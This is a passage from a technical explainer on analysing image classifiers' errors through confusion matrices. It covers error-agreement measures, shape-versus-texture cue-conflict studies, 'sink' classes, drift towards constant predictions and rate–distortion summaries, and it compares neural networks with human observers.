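The two systems gave the same answer on 21 of the 30, so s is 0.70. Each system answered "dog" 12 times and gave each of the other two answers 9 times, so e is 0.34. The misclassification agreement is 0.36 / 0.66, or 0.55. The systems often fail on different photographs, but when they fail on the same one, they tend to make the same mistake.

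This measure needs a lot of data, because only joint errors count. With 160 photographs instead of 1,000, the example would leave about five joint errors. The measure also needs enough classes. In a two-class task there is only one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong always agree. Even with three equally common classes, two systems that choose their wrong answers at random score 0.25 on average, because the formula for e does not account for the right answer being unavailable. With 16 classes this baseline falls to a negligible 0.004.

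Error consistency and misclassification agreement can differ sharply. Xu and colleagues (2026) compared people with one another and found that, under strong contrast reduction, they largely failed on the same images but rarely gave the same wrong answer. Under a mild version of Eidolon II, a local scrambling method, people failed on different images but made similar mistakes when they did fail on the same image. One explanation is that low contrast makes certain images unreadable without making them look like anything else, while scrambling makes some images look like a particular wrong object.

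Both measures require the two systems to classify the same images. That rules out comparing blurred photographs with a separate set of foggy ones, or using an old study that published only its confusion matrices. Class-level error divergence, which Xu and colleagues (2025) also introduced, avoids this requirement. It compares the smoothed rows of wrong answers from two matrices using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

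JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j)·log₂ [ P(j) / M(j) ] + ½ Σ Q(j)·log₂ [ Q(j) / M(j) ]

where P and Q are the two rows and M is their average. The result is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no answers in common. The divergence between the two systems is then

class-level error divergence = Σᵢ wᵢ · JSD(row i of system 1, row i of system 2)

where wᵢ is the share of the two systems' combined errors that fall on class i.

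For models A and B, the rows for cats and dogs give 0.50 and 0.51, and the row for trucks gives 0.05. The weighted divergence is 0.45, which confirms that these equally accurate models make very different mistakes. Almost all of the 0.05 for trucks comes from smoothing B's two errors.

Published values aren't always comparable, because the 2025 paper weights each class by its raw number of errors, while the 2026 paper uses shares. With raw numbers, the divergence between A and B would be about 107 instead of 0.45. It would also roughly double if the tester doubled the number of photographs, so shares are the better choice for an error map.

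| Measure | Data it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Right or wrong for each input, on the same inputs | Which wrong answers the systems give |
| Misclassification agreement | Each answer, on the same inputs, with many joint errors | Inputs that only one system gets wrong |
| Class-level error divergence | A confusion matrix for each system or condition | Which inputs fail, and how often |

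### When similar tables hide different failures

Two systems can have a low class-level error divergence and still fail on different images. For example, two models with identical confusion matrices may each mistake 20% of dogs for cats, one when the dog is small and the other when it faces away from the camera.

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) found such a difference between networks and primates in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*. They placed digital models of 24 objects on unrelated backgrounds, varying each object's position, size and pose. After seeing an image for a tenth of a second, 1,472 people and five macaques chose which of two objects it showed. This gave over a million trials. Networks performed the same tasks.

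Rajalingham and colleagues scored performance with d′, a measure that separates recognising an object from a habit of choosing it:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

d′ is Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of trucks labelled "truck", the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects labelled "truck", and Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. On the blurred photographs, model B labels 98% of trucks correctly and model A only 70%, but B also labels 56.5% of the animals "truck", compared with A's 7.5%. B's d′ for trucks is 1.89 and A's is 1.96, so A separates trucks from animals slightly better.

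They calculated these scores at different levels of detail. For 276 pairs of objects, such as dog and bear, the networks accurately predicted the primates' pattern of confusions. For 240 individual images, they subtracted each object's average score, leaving only the differences between images of the same object. At this level, monkeys matched people more closely than any network they tested. Size, position, pose and contrast didn't account for the networks' mismatch with people.

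Scores for single images are noisier than scores for objects, so a poor match between a network and people could reflect a lack of data. Rajalingham and colleagues therefore split each system's trials in half and measured how well the halves correlated. They then divided the correlation between network and people by the geometric mean of the two split-half correlations. For example, if a network and people correlate at 0.40, and their split-half correlations are 0.80 and 0.50, the corrected value is 0.40 / √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.63. The networks still fell short after this correction, so noise doesn't explain the result.

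These networks date from 2012 to 2016, and newer ones may match people better. With any network, though, a tester can use class-level tables to find which kinds of confusion a change causes, but needs answers to individual images to predict which photographs will fail.

### A map of distances between conditions

Because class-level error divergence doesn't need matching images, the tester can also use it to compare conditions for a single model. Twelve changes at eight severities give 96 matrices. Calculating the divergence between every pair produces a 96-by-96 table of distances, which is itself a map. If heavy blur and heavy compression lie close together, the model makes similar mistakes under both, even though the images look different. If light and heavy blur lie far apart, blur causes more than one kind of failure in that model.

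Xu and colleagues (2026) made such a map from people's errors and used it to calculate their effect sizes of 0.60 for difficulty and 0.16 for type of distortion. (The paper prints both as negative because errors within a group were closer together than errors between groups.) They also shuffled the group labels at random to see how often chance would produce such a result. The effect of difficulty was far larger than any the shuffling produced, while the effect of distortion type was weaker but still significant (p = 0.025).

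On the plot, conditions with a moderate loss of accuracy form a tight cluster, which may be partly due to smoothing. Among the harder conditions, some levels of the same distortion lie together, which suggests that the type of distortion matters more once images are badly damaged. A tester could check the role of smoothing by drawing the same number of errors from each condition before calculating the distances.

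The plot uses t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that near neighbours stay close. Large gaps on the page don't reliably correspond to large divergences, so the tester should read divergences from the table.

In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested 31 models to find which kind makes errors most like people's. They compared three groups: convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters; Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another; and vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text. For each model, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the agreement among people.

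The paper's abstract reports that CNNs match people better under moderate distortion and Vision Transformers under heavy distortion, but its introduction states the reverse. The results support the abstract. Under moderate distortion, CNNs and vision-language models both scored significantly higher than Vision Transformers. Under heavy distortion, Vision Transformers and vision-language models scored about the same, and both scored significantly higher than CNNs.

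Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal. CNNs struggled to recognise blurred images, and their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. A large gap in accuracy limits error consistency, and dividing by the agreement among people doesn't remove that limit. The groups also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network design.

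### Errors that the change didn't cause

Some confusions come from mistakes in the training labels. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort small photographs into animals and objects. They first labelled 30% of the cats "object", which mislabelled only 3% of the training set, then trained the network until it reproduced every training label. On new photographs, the network labelled roughly 30% of cats "object", and its labels for other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

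The network also reproduced more complicated labelling errors. In another experiment with ten classes, each label had a 50% chance of being kept and 20% and 30% chances of being changed to two particular wrong classes. The network's confusion matrix on new photographs closely resembled the matrix used to corrupt the labels. A tester who saw only the network's matrix might conclude that the confused classes looked alike to the network, when those classes had been chosen at random.

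The effect didn't appear in a simpler network that couldn't tell cats from dogs, or when training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. The experiments used test photographs from the same collection as the training data, so they don't show how blur or noise affects these confusions.

The mix of classes in the training data can produce a similar error pattern. Nakkiran and Bansal trained several kinds of classifier on data in which the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest. On test data with the same imbalance, the classifiers predicted each class about as often as it occurred in training, even when up to 41% of their predictions were wrong. Model B might therefore favour "truck" partly because its training data contained many trucks.

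The matrix for unchanged images protects best against both problems. When the training data are available, the tester should also check a sample of labels for the classes the model confuses most.

Training also adds variation. A network starts from random internal numbers and receives its training images in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds can make different mistakes, and bootstrapping the test images doesn't measure this variation.

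Nakkiran and Bansal offer a rough idea of its size. They conjecture, with support from experiments, that two networks of the same type agree with each other about as often as each is right, provided that both fit their training data perfectly. Two networks with 90% accuracy would then give the same answer on about 90% of test images. They would give the same wrong answer on at most 5% of images, so the other network wouldn't repeat at least half of each network's errors. But both would be wrong on at least 5% of images, which gives an error consistency of at least 0.44. Nakkiran and Bansal trained their networks on separate samples of the data, so networks that differ only in their seed might agree more. The conjecture is also less accurate on data unlike the training data, and most conditions in an error map are of that kind.

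A tester who can train the model should train it with several seeds and make a separate set of matrices for each. The divergence between two designs means little if two seeds of the same design differ as much. Most people who test a commercial model can't retrain it, so their error map describes one trained copy, and they need to count the errors again when the developer replaces it.

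## Inferring what a model relies on from its wrong answers

Model B may label blurred cats "truck" because they share a feature with trucks, such as a smooth, solid outline, or because "truck" is its default answer. Both explanations predict "truck", and a wrong answer supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The inference is safer when the tester decides in advance which feature each wrong answer would indicate, then builds images in which those features correspond to different labels.

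### Setting two cues against each other

A cue is a property of an image that helps to identify its class, such as an object's outline or the pattern on its surface. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the outline and the fur indicate "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. A cue-conflict image combines cues from different classes, such as the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. If a network labels that image "elephant", it classified the image by its skin rather than its outline.

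In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They took the shapes from 160 photographs of objects and the textures from 48 pictures of surfaces. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly, so a network that missed the cat in the combined image could still recognise it in the original photograph. Ten people also classified the images and were told that there were no right or wrong answers.

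The researchers then calculated each system's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures describe an early generation.

Simpler tests had also suggested that the networks rely on texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but almost no texture. But these images look very different from the training photographs, and that difference alone could have caused the failures. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

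To find out where the preference for texture came from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on the originals, so the training data must explain much of the difference. A second experiment suggests that the original photographs encourage the use of texture because local texture alone often indicates the class. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

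The texture explanation also led to the prediction that a network relying on shape would tolerate noise better, because noise easily disrupts texture but leaves outlines mostly intact. Although the retrained network had not trained on any of the distortions tested, it did better than the original on all of them except blur.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

The shape bias formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose one network gives 60 shape answers, 30 texture answers and 10 others, while a second gives 20 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 70 others. Both have a shape bias of 67%, but most of the second network's answers match neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks, so an error map should give the share of "neither" answers beside the score.

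The shape and texture cues are also not fully separate. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which outlines from the texture picture remain in the combined image. Some of the original textures consisted of many copies of one object, such as a wall of bottles. A network that labels such an image "bottle" may have recognised a small bottle shape.

A third problem is that the score measures only which cue the model follows, so a slight preference can look like complete dependence. A network might be able to identify a cat from either its outline or its fur alone, but give the fur slightly more weight. It would then choose the texture answer on every cue-conflict image, for a shape bias of 0%, yet still recognise the cat if the fur pattern disappeared.

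Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much each suppression mattered. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts of an object. This reliance was considerably weaker in networks with modern training methods or designs, including Vision Transformers. According to both studies, the older networks depended heavily on small regions of the image, but the studies differ on what the networks took from those regions. The cue-conflict results are weak evidence on that point because of the leaked outlines.

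The dominant cue also varied by field. Models for ordinary photographs relied mainly on shape, models for medical images relied mainly on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A shape-bias score from ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to which cue a medical-imaging model relies on.

### Cue conflict in recent models

Recent models that accept both images and text can be tested with a different conflict, in which the image shows one thing and the text claims another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave models two slightly different cues to the same quantity. Because the answer is a number, its position between the two cues shows how much weight each received. If the image indicates 0.40, the text indicates 0.50 and the model answers 0.47, the image has a weight of 0.3.

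The study also worked out what the weight should have been. It measured each model's errors with one cue at a time, then calculated the weights of an ideal observer, who trusts the more reliable cue more. The standard rule is

ideal image weight = (1 / σ²_image) / (1 / σ²_image + 1 / σ²_text)

where σ is the spread of the errors made with that cue alone. If the spread is 0.02 for the image and 0.04 for the text, the image should get a weight of 0.8.

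The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, and the ideal weight from 0.15 to 0.54. Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal were the worst at reading the ruler in the picture, and they fell further below the ideal than any other model, even though the ideal already accounts for their poor reading. However, on 39% of the conflict trials the image's value lay outside the interval stated in the text, so an observer might reasonably discard one cue instead of averaging the two.

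Models followed the image much more often in a second experiment, where it conflicted with what they had learned about the usual colours of things. They reported the unusual colour shown on 64% to 79% of clear images. Vo and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with altered pictures of animals and logos, where models gave the usual answer in about three quarters of cases. The two studies used different models, but the results suggest that a model can follow the image on one question and its prior knowledge on another. Tests of language models use the same design when they include examples where a suspected shortcut, such as counting shared words, gives the wrong answer.

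### Reading confusions that nobody planned

Most rows of an error map come from changes such as blur, for which nobody has matched wrong answers to cues. The tester has to infer the cause from the confusions, but the same pattern usually has several possible causes.

When a model confuses only similar classes, as model A does with cats and dogs, the input change has probably removed the details that distinguish those classes and kept the features they share. The evidence that the classes are similar must come from a source other than the errors, as Miller and Nicely's consonant features did, or the argument is circular. Mislabelled training data can produce the same pattern of errors.

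Errors spread evenly over the wrong classes suggest that the change has left little information about the class and that the model does not favour any one class. But pooling results across noise levels can also produce an even spread. If a network labels everything "dog" at one noise level and "bottle" at another, its errors look more scattered in the combined matrix than they are at either level.

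A sink is the easiest pattern to spot and perhaps the hardest to explain. Geirhos and colleagues looked for sinks in the original 16-class experiments by measuring the entropy of each system's answers:

H = −Σ p(j) · log₂ p(j)

where p(j) is the share of all answers that went to class j. With equal numbers of images in 16 classes, H is 4 bits if the system uses every answer equally often and 0 if it always gives the same one. For models A and B, which have only three answers, the maximum is 1.58 bits. Model A scores 1.58 and model B 1.17.

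People spread their answers roughly evenly over the 16 classes, even when distortion was strong, but the three networks' answers became concentrated in a few classes as distortion increased. ResNet-152 classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as "bottle", and images with phase noise as "dog" or "bird". The frequency of each class in the training data did not fully explain this bias.

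The researchers also considered flattening a network's probabilities and then sampling its answers from them. This would spread the answers more evenly, but accuracy would fall dramatically. The network's second and third choices evidently contained too little information to make a biased network guess well.

### Drift towards a constant answer

One explanation of sinks is that a network falls back on a default when an image is unlike anything in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that this default is the best answer the network could give without seeing the input at all. They call it the optimal constant solution:

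f* = argmin_c (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels, L is the penalty that training is designed to reduce, and c is a single answer used for every input. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If half of model B's training photographs showed trucks and a quarter each showed cats and dogs, its default would be 50% "truck", 25% "cat" and 25% "dog", so its top answer on very strange images would always be "truck".

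To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained a separate, simple classifier to tell the training data from the changed data. The easier they were to tell apart, the further out of distribution they considered the changed data. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and its optimal constant solution. Across eight data sets, mostly of images but including product reviews, the predictions moved closer to the constant as the data got further out of distribution.

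Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming values by learned weights and adds learned constants. In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training images produce values that line up with the weights, so the signal stays strong. Values from unfamiliar images line up less well, and the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output with the signal set to zero near the end of the network, it came close to the optimal constant solution. They proved parts of this account, but only for simplified networks.

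Another experiment changed the default. The researchers trained a network to predict the reward for each action: 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. This network declined more often as the researchers added noise, while a standard classifier almost never did. The result is good evidence that the training objective helps determine a network's default response to unfamiliar inputs.

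The account has exceptions. Adversarial images, altered to fool the network, pushed predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant as the faces were blurred. Adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, instead made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though they did not test this.

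The evidence from text is also weaker than it looks. For the product reviews, the researchers kept only the out-of-distribution examples that the network got wrong, to make the shift stronger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could have produced some of the drift.

Even where drift occurs, it may not explain which class becomes the sink. ImageNet has similar numbers of training photographs for most of its 1,000 classes, so the optimal constant solution is nearly flat. More than a hundred of the classes are dog breeds. If a network's probabilities were completely flat, summing them within the 16 categories would give "dog" the highest total, at more than 10%. That could account for some of ResNet-152's "dog" answers under phase noise, but not for "bottle" under uniform noise. Perhaps drift flattens the probabilities, and whatever remains of the image,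 including the noise itself, then makes a particular class the most likely answer.

### Measuring lopsided confusions

Caglar and colleagues measure the asymmetry of a confusion matrix in two ways. Let C(i, j) be the share of class i images classified as j. Breadth is the share of class pairs for which C(i, j) and C(j, i) differ. Strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs.

Both toy models have a breadth of 1, because all three of their class pairs are at least slightly unequal. Model A's strength is 0.05, the average of its differences of 0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Model B's strength is much higher at 0.37, the average of 0.01, 0.54 and 0.57.

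| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.712 | 0.535 |
| Strength | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Share of errors going to the three largest receiving classes | 41% | 63% |
| Share of conditions in which the most frequent main receiver came first | 73% | 21% to 46%, depending on the network |

The networks' main sinks changed with the condition, and each network had between 7 and 18 different ones over the full set of conditions. In the example matrices for ResNet-152, the main sink was "dog" under Eidolon II, while "bottle", "chair" and "clock" were the main sinks when only fine detail remained. Under uniform noise the sinks were "dog" and "keyboard", although the same network had answered almost only "bottle" when Geirhos and colleagues made the noise strong. The sink therefore seems to depend on the severity of the change as well as its type, which is hard to explain with a single default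 class.

Strength is more trustworthy than breadth, because breadth rises with the number of trials, as other counts of confused pairs do. Caglar and colleagues had enough data to analyse only five or six people individually. When they reduced the pooled human data to one person's number of trials, breadth fell to 0.33, about the same as the individuals' 0.32. They therefore describe human breadth as a property of the group.

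The low strength also holds for individuals. Each person scored between 0.024 and 0.043, while standard networks and most of those trained on distorted images scored between 0.121 and 0.154. Having few trials can't explain the low human scores, because sparse data tend to inflate strength by hiding small differences.

Trial counts also complicate a comparison with 15 newer networks, including Vision Transformers and CLIP. People had a breadth of 0.923, and the network families ranged from 0.451 to 0.720. But the human matrices contained about 308 trials per class and the networks' only about 77, so some of the gap in breadth must come from the amount of data. Networks trained on repainted photographs to remedy texture bias still had a strength of 0.055, compared with 0.022 for people.

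Training on distorted images changed the pattern but did not make it match people's. Networks trained on one distortion had a breadth of 0.503 and a strength of 0.030, and those trained on mixtures of noise had a breadth of 0.583 and a strength of 0.025. Their overall lopsidedness no longer differed significantly from people's, but their inequalities were fewer and smaller. This may be partly because the networks were more accurate. They were right on 78.9% and 77.5% of images, compared with 56.4% for people, and fewer errors leave less room for large inequalities.

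Because sixteen classes is few, Caglar and colleagues also tested three networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with noise, blur and reduced contrast. Most pairs of classes were never confused, which made breadth impossible to estimate, so they instead calculated the effective number of wrong answers for each class. This is n if the class's errors divide evenly among n classes, and lower if a few of those classes receive most of them. In the 11 conditions with enough errors, this number averaged between 4 and 24. Simulated matrices with the same number of errors and no strong sinks gave about 46.

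This confirms that the networks' errors are concentrated, but not that the networks have sinks in the usual sense, because each class had its own few wrong answers and no small group of classes attracted errors from all the others. Many ImageNet classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog, and confusing related classes would give the same result. The test also had no human participants. In simulations, Caglar and colleagues found that broad, weak inequalities and sinks have opposite effects on how efficiently a system trades information for errors.

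### What a confusion matrix cannot settle

Networks that rely on different features can produce the same matrix. One network might tell cats from dogs by their ears and another by their fur. If blur destroys both features equally, the two networks could make identical errors. Their matrices would then not help predict that only the first network should struggle with a dog whose ears are folded back. Testing a larger number of blurred photographs would make each cell more precise but would not show which feature each network uses.

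Correct answers can hide just as much about what a model relies on. Suppose a network labels an image "cat" whenever it contains enough cat fur, wherever the fur is. It makes no errors on a test of ordinary photographs, because real cats have their fur in the usual places. Only a test with scrambled images of cats would show that the network ignores the arrangement. Invariances within a class generally don't show up in a confusion matrix, because the answer stays correct.

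*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to expose some of these invariances. The method adjusts an artificial input until it produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen layer of a network. The network then processes the adjusted input, called a model metamer, almost identically to the natural one from that layer onwards.

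Metamers made from the late layers of vision and hearing networks were often completely unrecognisable to people. Other networks also often failed to recognise them, which suggests that some invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task. Making metamers requires access to the network's activations, unlike making a confusion matrix. It also reveals inputs that the network can't tell apart, but doesn't show how often similar inputs would occur in use.

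### Experiments that separate the explanations

To find out whether a model relies on a feature, the tester has to change that feature and leave the rest of the image alone. The most useful experiment is one where rival explanations predict different answers.

| Observation | Rival explanations | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A cat with elephant skin gets the answer "elephant" | Surface pattern, or small shapes left over from the texture picture | Suppress the pattern and the small shapes separately in ordinary photographs |
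| Blurred cats get the answer "truck" | A default answer, or a feature that blurred cats share with trucks | Test blank images, and check how much probability "truck" receives |
| Blurred cats and dogs get mixed up | Lost detail, or wrong training labels | Count the same confusion on sharp photographs, and inspect the labels |
| Noisy faces get higher ages | Noise that resembles wrinkles, or a general effect of unfamiliar images | Add the noise only to the skin, then only to the background |

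Model B's probabilities could be especially informative. If B is drifting towards a default, its probability for "truck" should approach the share of trucks in its training data as the blur increases. If it is responding to a truck-like feature, the probability could rise to 90% or more. A tester who sees only the final answers can instead add the suspected feature to sharp photographs of cats. If B relies on a smooth, solid outline, it should label some of those cats "truck".

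An intervention can change more than the feature being tested. Removing texture from a photograph, for example, also makes it look unfamiliar, which was the problem with silhouettes. The tester needs comparison images that are equally unfamiliar but keep their texture. If accuracy falls as much on those images, the loss of texture isn't enough to explain the drop.

Retraining can also change more than the intended feature. The network trained on repainted photographs tolerated noise better but blur worse, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contained an unusual amount of fine detail, which blur removes. Some of the network's other gains might also come from this detail rather than from its greater use of shape. Training another copy on pictures with the same extra detail but their original textures would help separate the two effects.

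## Summarising a confusion matrix as an information trade-off

An error map with 96 conditions contains 96 confusion matrices, too many to compare by eye. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, offers one way to reduce each matrix to a few numbers. It gives the least information a system must keep about its input to hold the severity of its errors at a given level.

### Information and the cost of errors

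Information theory treats a classifier as a noisy channel. The true class is the input, the classifier's answer is the output, and the confusion matrix gives the probability of each answer for each class. The mutual information between class and answer, which Miller and Nicely calculated for consonants, is how much one learns about the class from the answer. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

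With three equally common classes, a perfect classifier transmits 1.58 bits per photograph. On blurred photographs, model A transmits 0.33 bits and model B 0.37. The two models are equally accurate, but B transmits slightly more because its rare "cat" answers are reliable. They are right 42 times out of 45, compared with 55 out of 106 for A.

Mutual information alone is not enough to score a classifier. A classifier that labelled every cat "dog", every dog "cat" and every truck "truck" would transmit all 1.58 bits and still be wrong on two thirds of the photographs. The theory therefore adds a penalty ρ(x, y) for answering y when the true class is x. The distortion D is the average penalty over all inputs. If the penalty is 1 for every error and 0 for every right answer, D is the error rate.

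The rate–distortion frontier is then

R(D) = the smallest mutual information of any channel whose average cost is at most D

No classifier can lie below this curve. For 16 equally likely classes and equal costs, the formula is

R(D) = log₂ 16 − H(D) − D · log₂ 15, with H(D) = −D · log₂ D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D)

Naming one of 16 classes exactly takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A system that may be wrong 10% of the time needs only 3.14 bits, because it doesn't have to specify whether its answer is right, which saves 0.47 bits, or which of the other 15 classes is the true one when its answer is wrong, which saves 0.39 bits.

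Reducing the error rate by a given amount takes more information when errors are rarer. Cutting it from 50% to 40% takes 0.42 extra bits, while cutting it from 10% to zero takes 0.86.

The 3.14 bits assume that errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. If each class instead had one fixed partner that received all its errors, a 10% error rate would take 3.53 bits. If all errors are equally bad, the extra 0.39 bits are wasted because they don't make the system more accurate. But some errors may matter less than others. If confusing cats with dogs didn't matter, a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks would need only 0.92 bits to avoid every error that did, because it would only have to separate animals from trucks.

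A pattern in the errors can therefore mean that a system wastes information or that it treats some mistakes as less serious than others. The method below assumes that the system wastes no information, then works out how serious each kind of mistake would have to be for the observed errors to be optimal.

### From efficient coding to Shepard's law

Any channel on the frontier has the form

q(y|x) = p(y) · exp(−λ · ρ(x, y)) / Z(x)

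where p(y) is how often the system gives answer y overall, and Z(x) makes each row add up to 1. The number λ sets how strongly costs count. At λ = 0 the answers ignore the input, and as λ grows the system avoids expensive mistakes more strictly. In the 16-class case with equal costs, λ = 4.9 gives the 10% error rate.

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, connected this formula to Shepard's law. When q(y|x) supplies the confusion probabilities in Shepard's similarity score, the answer frequencies and the Z terms cancel. If right answers cost nothing, what remains is

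g(i, j) = exp( −λ · [ρ(i, j) + ρ(j, i)] / 2 )

The similarity of two classes falls exponentially with the average loss from confusing them. This exponential form follows from using limited information efficiently, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

However, this version of the law uses the cost of a mix-up where Shepard used distance in a psychological space. The two versions agree only if that cost grows in proportion to the distance.

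Deriving the costs from the confusions themselves creates a more serious problem. Any confusion matrix without empty cells, with entries C(y|x), lies exactly on the frontier if the costs are set to ρ(x, y) = −ln[C(y|x) / p(y)] / λ. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a system compresses information efficiently, unless something else restricts the costs.

The calculation is still a useful way to redescribe errors. This table gives the costs for models A and B with λ = 1, shifted so that right answers cost zero:

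| Mistake | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "dog" | 0.40 | 2.62 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 0.37 | 3.02 |
| Cat labelled "truck" | 1.84 | 1.28 |
| Dog labelled "truck" | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| Truck labelled "cat" | 1.83 | 3.04 |
| Truck labelled "dog" | 1.72 | 3.02 |

A's costs are nearly symmetric and look like distances, with cats and dogs close together and trucks further off. B's lowest-cost mistake is labelling an animal "truck". B's costs are less lopsided than its confusions because p(y) already accounts for B's tendency to answer "truck". These costs only describe the pattern of errors, so a rare mistake gets a high cost whether or not anything in training penalised it.

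### Recovering the frontier from the errors

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off*, applied this reasoning to the 16-class benchmark in March. (The latest version has the title *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*.) Their April paper on lopsided confusions uses the same method and gives its settings in more detail. The procedure for one system, change and severity is:

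1. Row-normalise the confusion matrix.
2. Search for costs whose best channel reproduces the confusions closely, with a penalty for implausible costs. The penalty favours expensive errors, nearly free right answers and equal costs in both directions, so lopsided costs appear only where the data demand them. Then subtract the smallest cost from the whole table.
3. Pick a value of λ and give every answer the same frequency p(y). Calculate q(y|x) from the formula above, update p(y) to match the answers that this channel gives, and repeat until the values settle. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.
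4. Calculate the mutual information and average cost of the settled channel, which give one point on the frontier. Repeat with 50 values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000.
5. Measure the curve's slope β (the median slope between neighbouring points), its curvature κ (the variance of those slopes) and the area under it.

The second step takes about 50 minutes per matrix on two processor cores, and tracing the curve takes seconds.

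A steep slope means that each further reduction in cost takes a lot of extra information. Zero curvature means that this amount is the same all along the curve. High curvature means that it changes sharply, which Caglar and colleagues interpret as brittleness.

The name "efficiency" for this area is confusing because a higher frontier means a system needs more information to reach the same average cost. The area also depends on the size of the costs. Doubling every cost doubles the curve's width and therefore the area. The method assigns high costs to accurate systems' mistakes because they are rare, which probably explains much of the close correlation between area and accuracy (0.92 to 0.96 in one of the March analyses).

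The two papers treat the sign of the slope differently. Their shared formula gives a negative number because the information needed falls as the tolerated cost rises, so in the April paper a steeper frontier has a lower β. The March paper's main comparisons use the logarithm of β, which requires a positive number. There, β must be the slope's absolute value, and a steeper frontier has a higher β, although one of the March paper's supplementary tables still lists negative slopes.

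β and κ also depend on the range of λ. When Caglar and colleagues tried other ranges in the April paper, κ changed by up to four orders of magnitude, while the average area changed by less than 4%. The latest March version starts its range at 0.1 instead of 0.001, so β and κ aren't directly comparable between the papers.

### People and 18 networks

In the March paper, Caglar and colleagues first checked how well the inferred costs reproduced the confusions. The typical error in a wrong-answer cell was 0.018 for people and between 0.010 and 0.032 for the groups of networks. They consider this a good fit, but the values in these cells are also small. A system that is right on 56% of images averages only 0.03 per wrong-answer cell.

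Caglar and colleagues also compared Shepard's similarity scores, which normally lie between 0 and 1, with the exponential curve that the theory predicts. The median error was 0.023 for people, 0.025 for Vision Transformers and 0.049 for three standard convolutional networks. The curve fits the BagNets, two networks that see only small patches of an image, very badly, with a median error of 0.491. They conclude that people and networks follow a common principle of compression. The BagNets are an awkward exception, and the good fits elsewhere can't establish much, because suitable costs exist for any matrix without empty cells.

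The differences between systems are more informative. The researchers compared 15 of the networks with people in 73 matched conditions. For six of these networks, the table shows the magnitude of the slope and the curvature as multiples of the human values.

| Network | Accuracy compared with people | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | −33.9 points | 2.71 | 79 |
| InfoMin | +0.1 points | 1.33 | 1.88 |
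| CLIP | +2.5 points | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| BiT-M (smaller version) | +4.8 points | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| ViT-L/16 | +10.4 points | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| SWAG ViT-L/16 | +10.4 points | 1.03 | 0.65 |

InfoMin and CLIP are the most useful comparisons, because their accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's but their slopes and curvatures did. The last two networks didn't differ significantly from people in slope or curvature, but they were much more accurate. After a statistical adjustment for accuracy, every family of networks had a steeper and more curved frontier than people.

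Some of this gap may come from the amount of data. These networks' matrices contained about a quarter as many trials as the human ones, and the method can infer from an empty cell only that a mistake carries a high penalty. However, three standard networks in the older, denser data set suggest that the gap is real. Their accuracy was within two points of people's, but their slopes were about twice as steep and their curvatures were 2.1 to 2.3 times as high.

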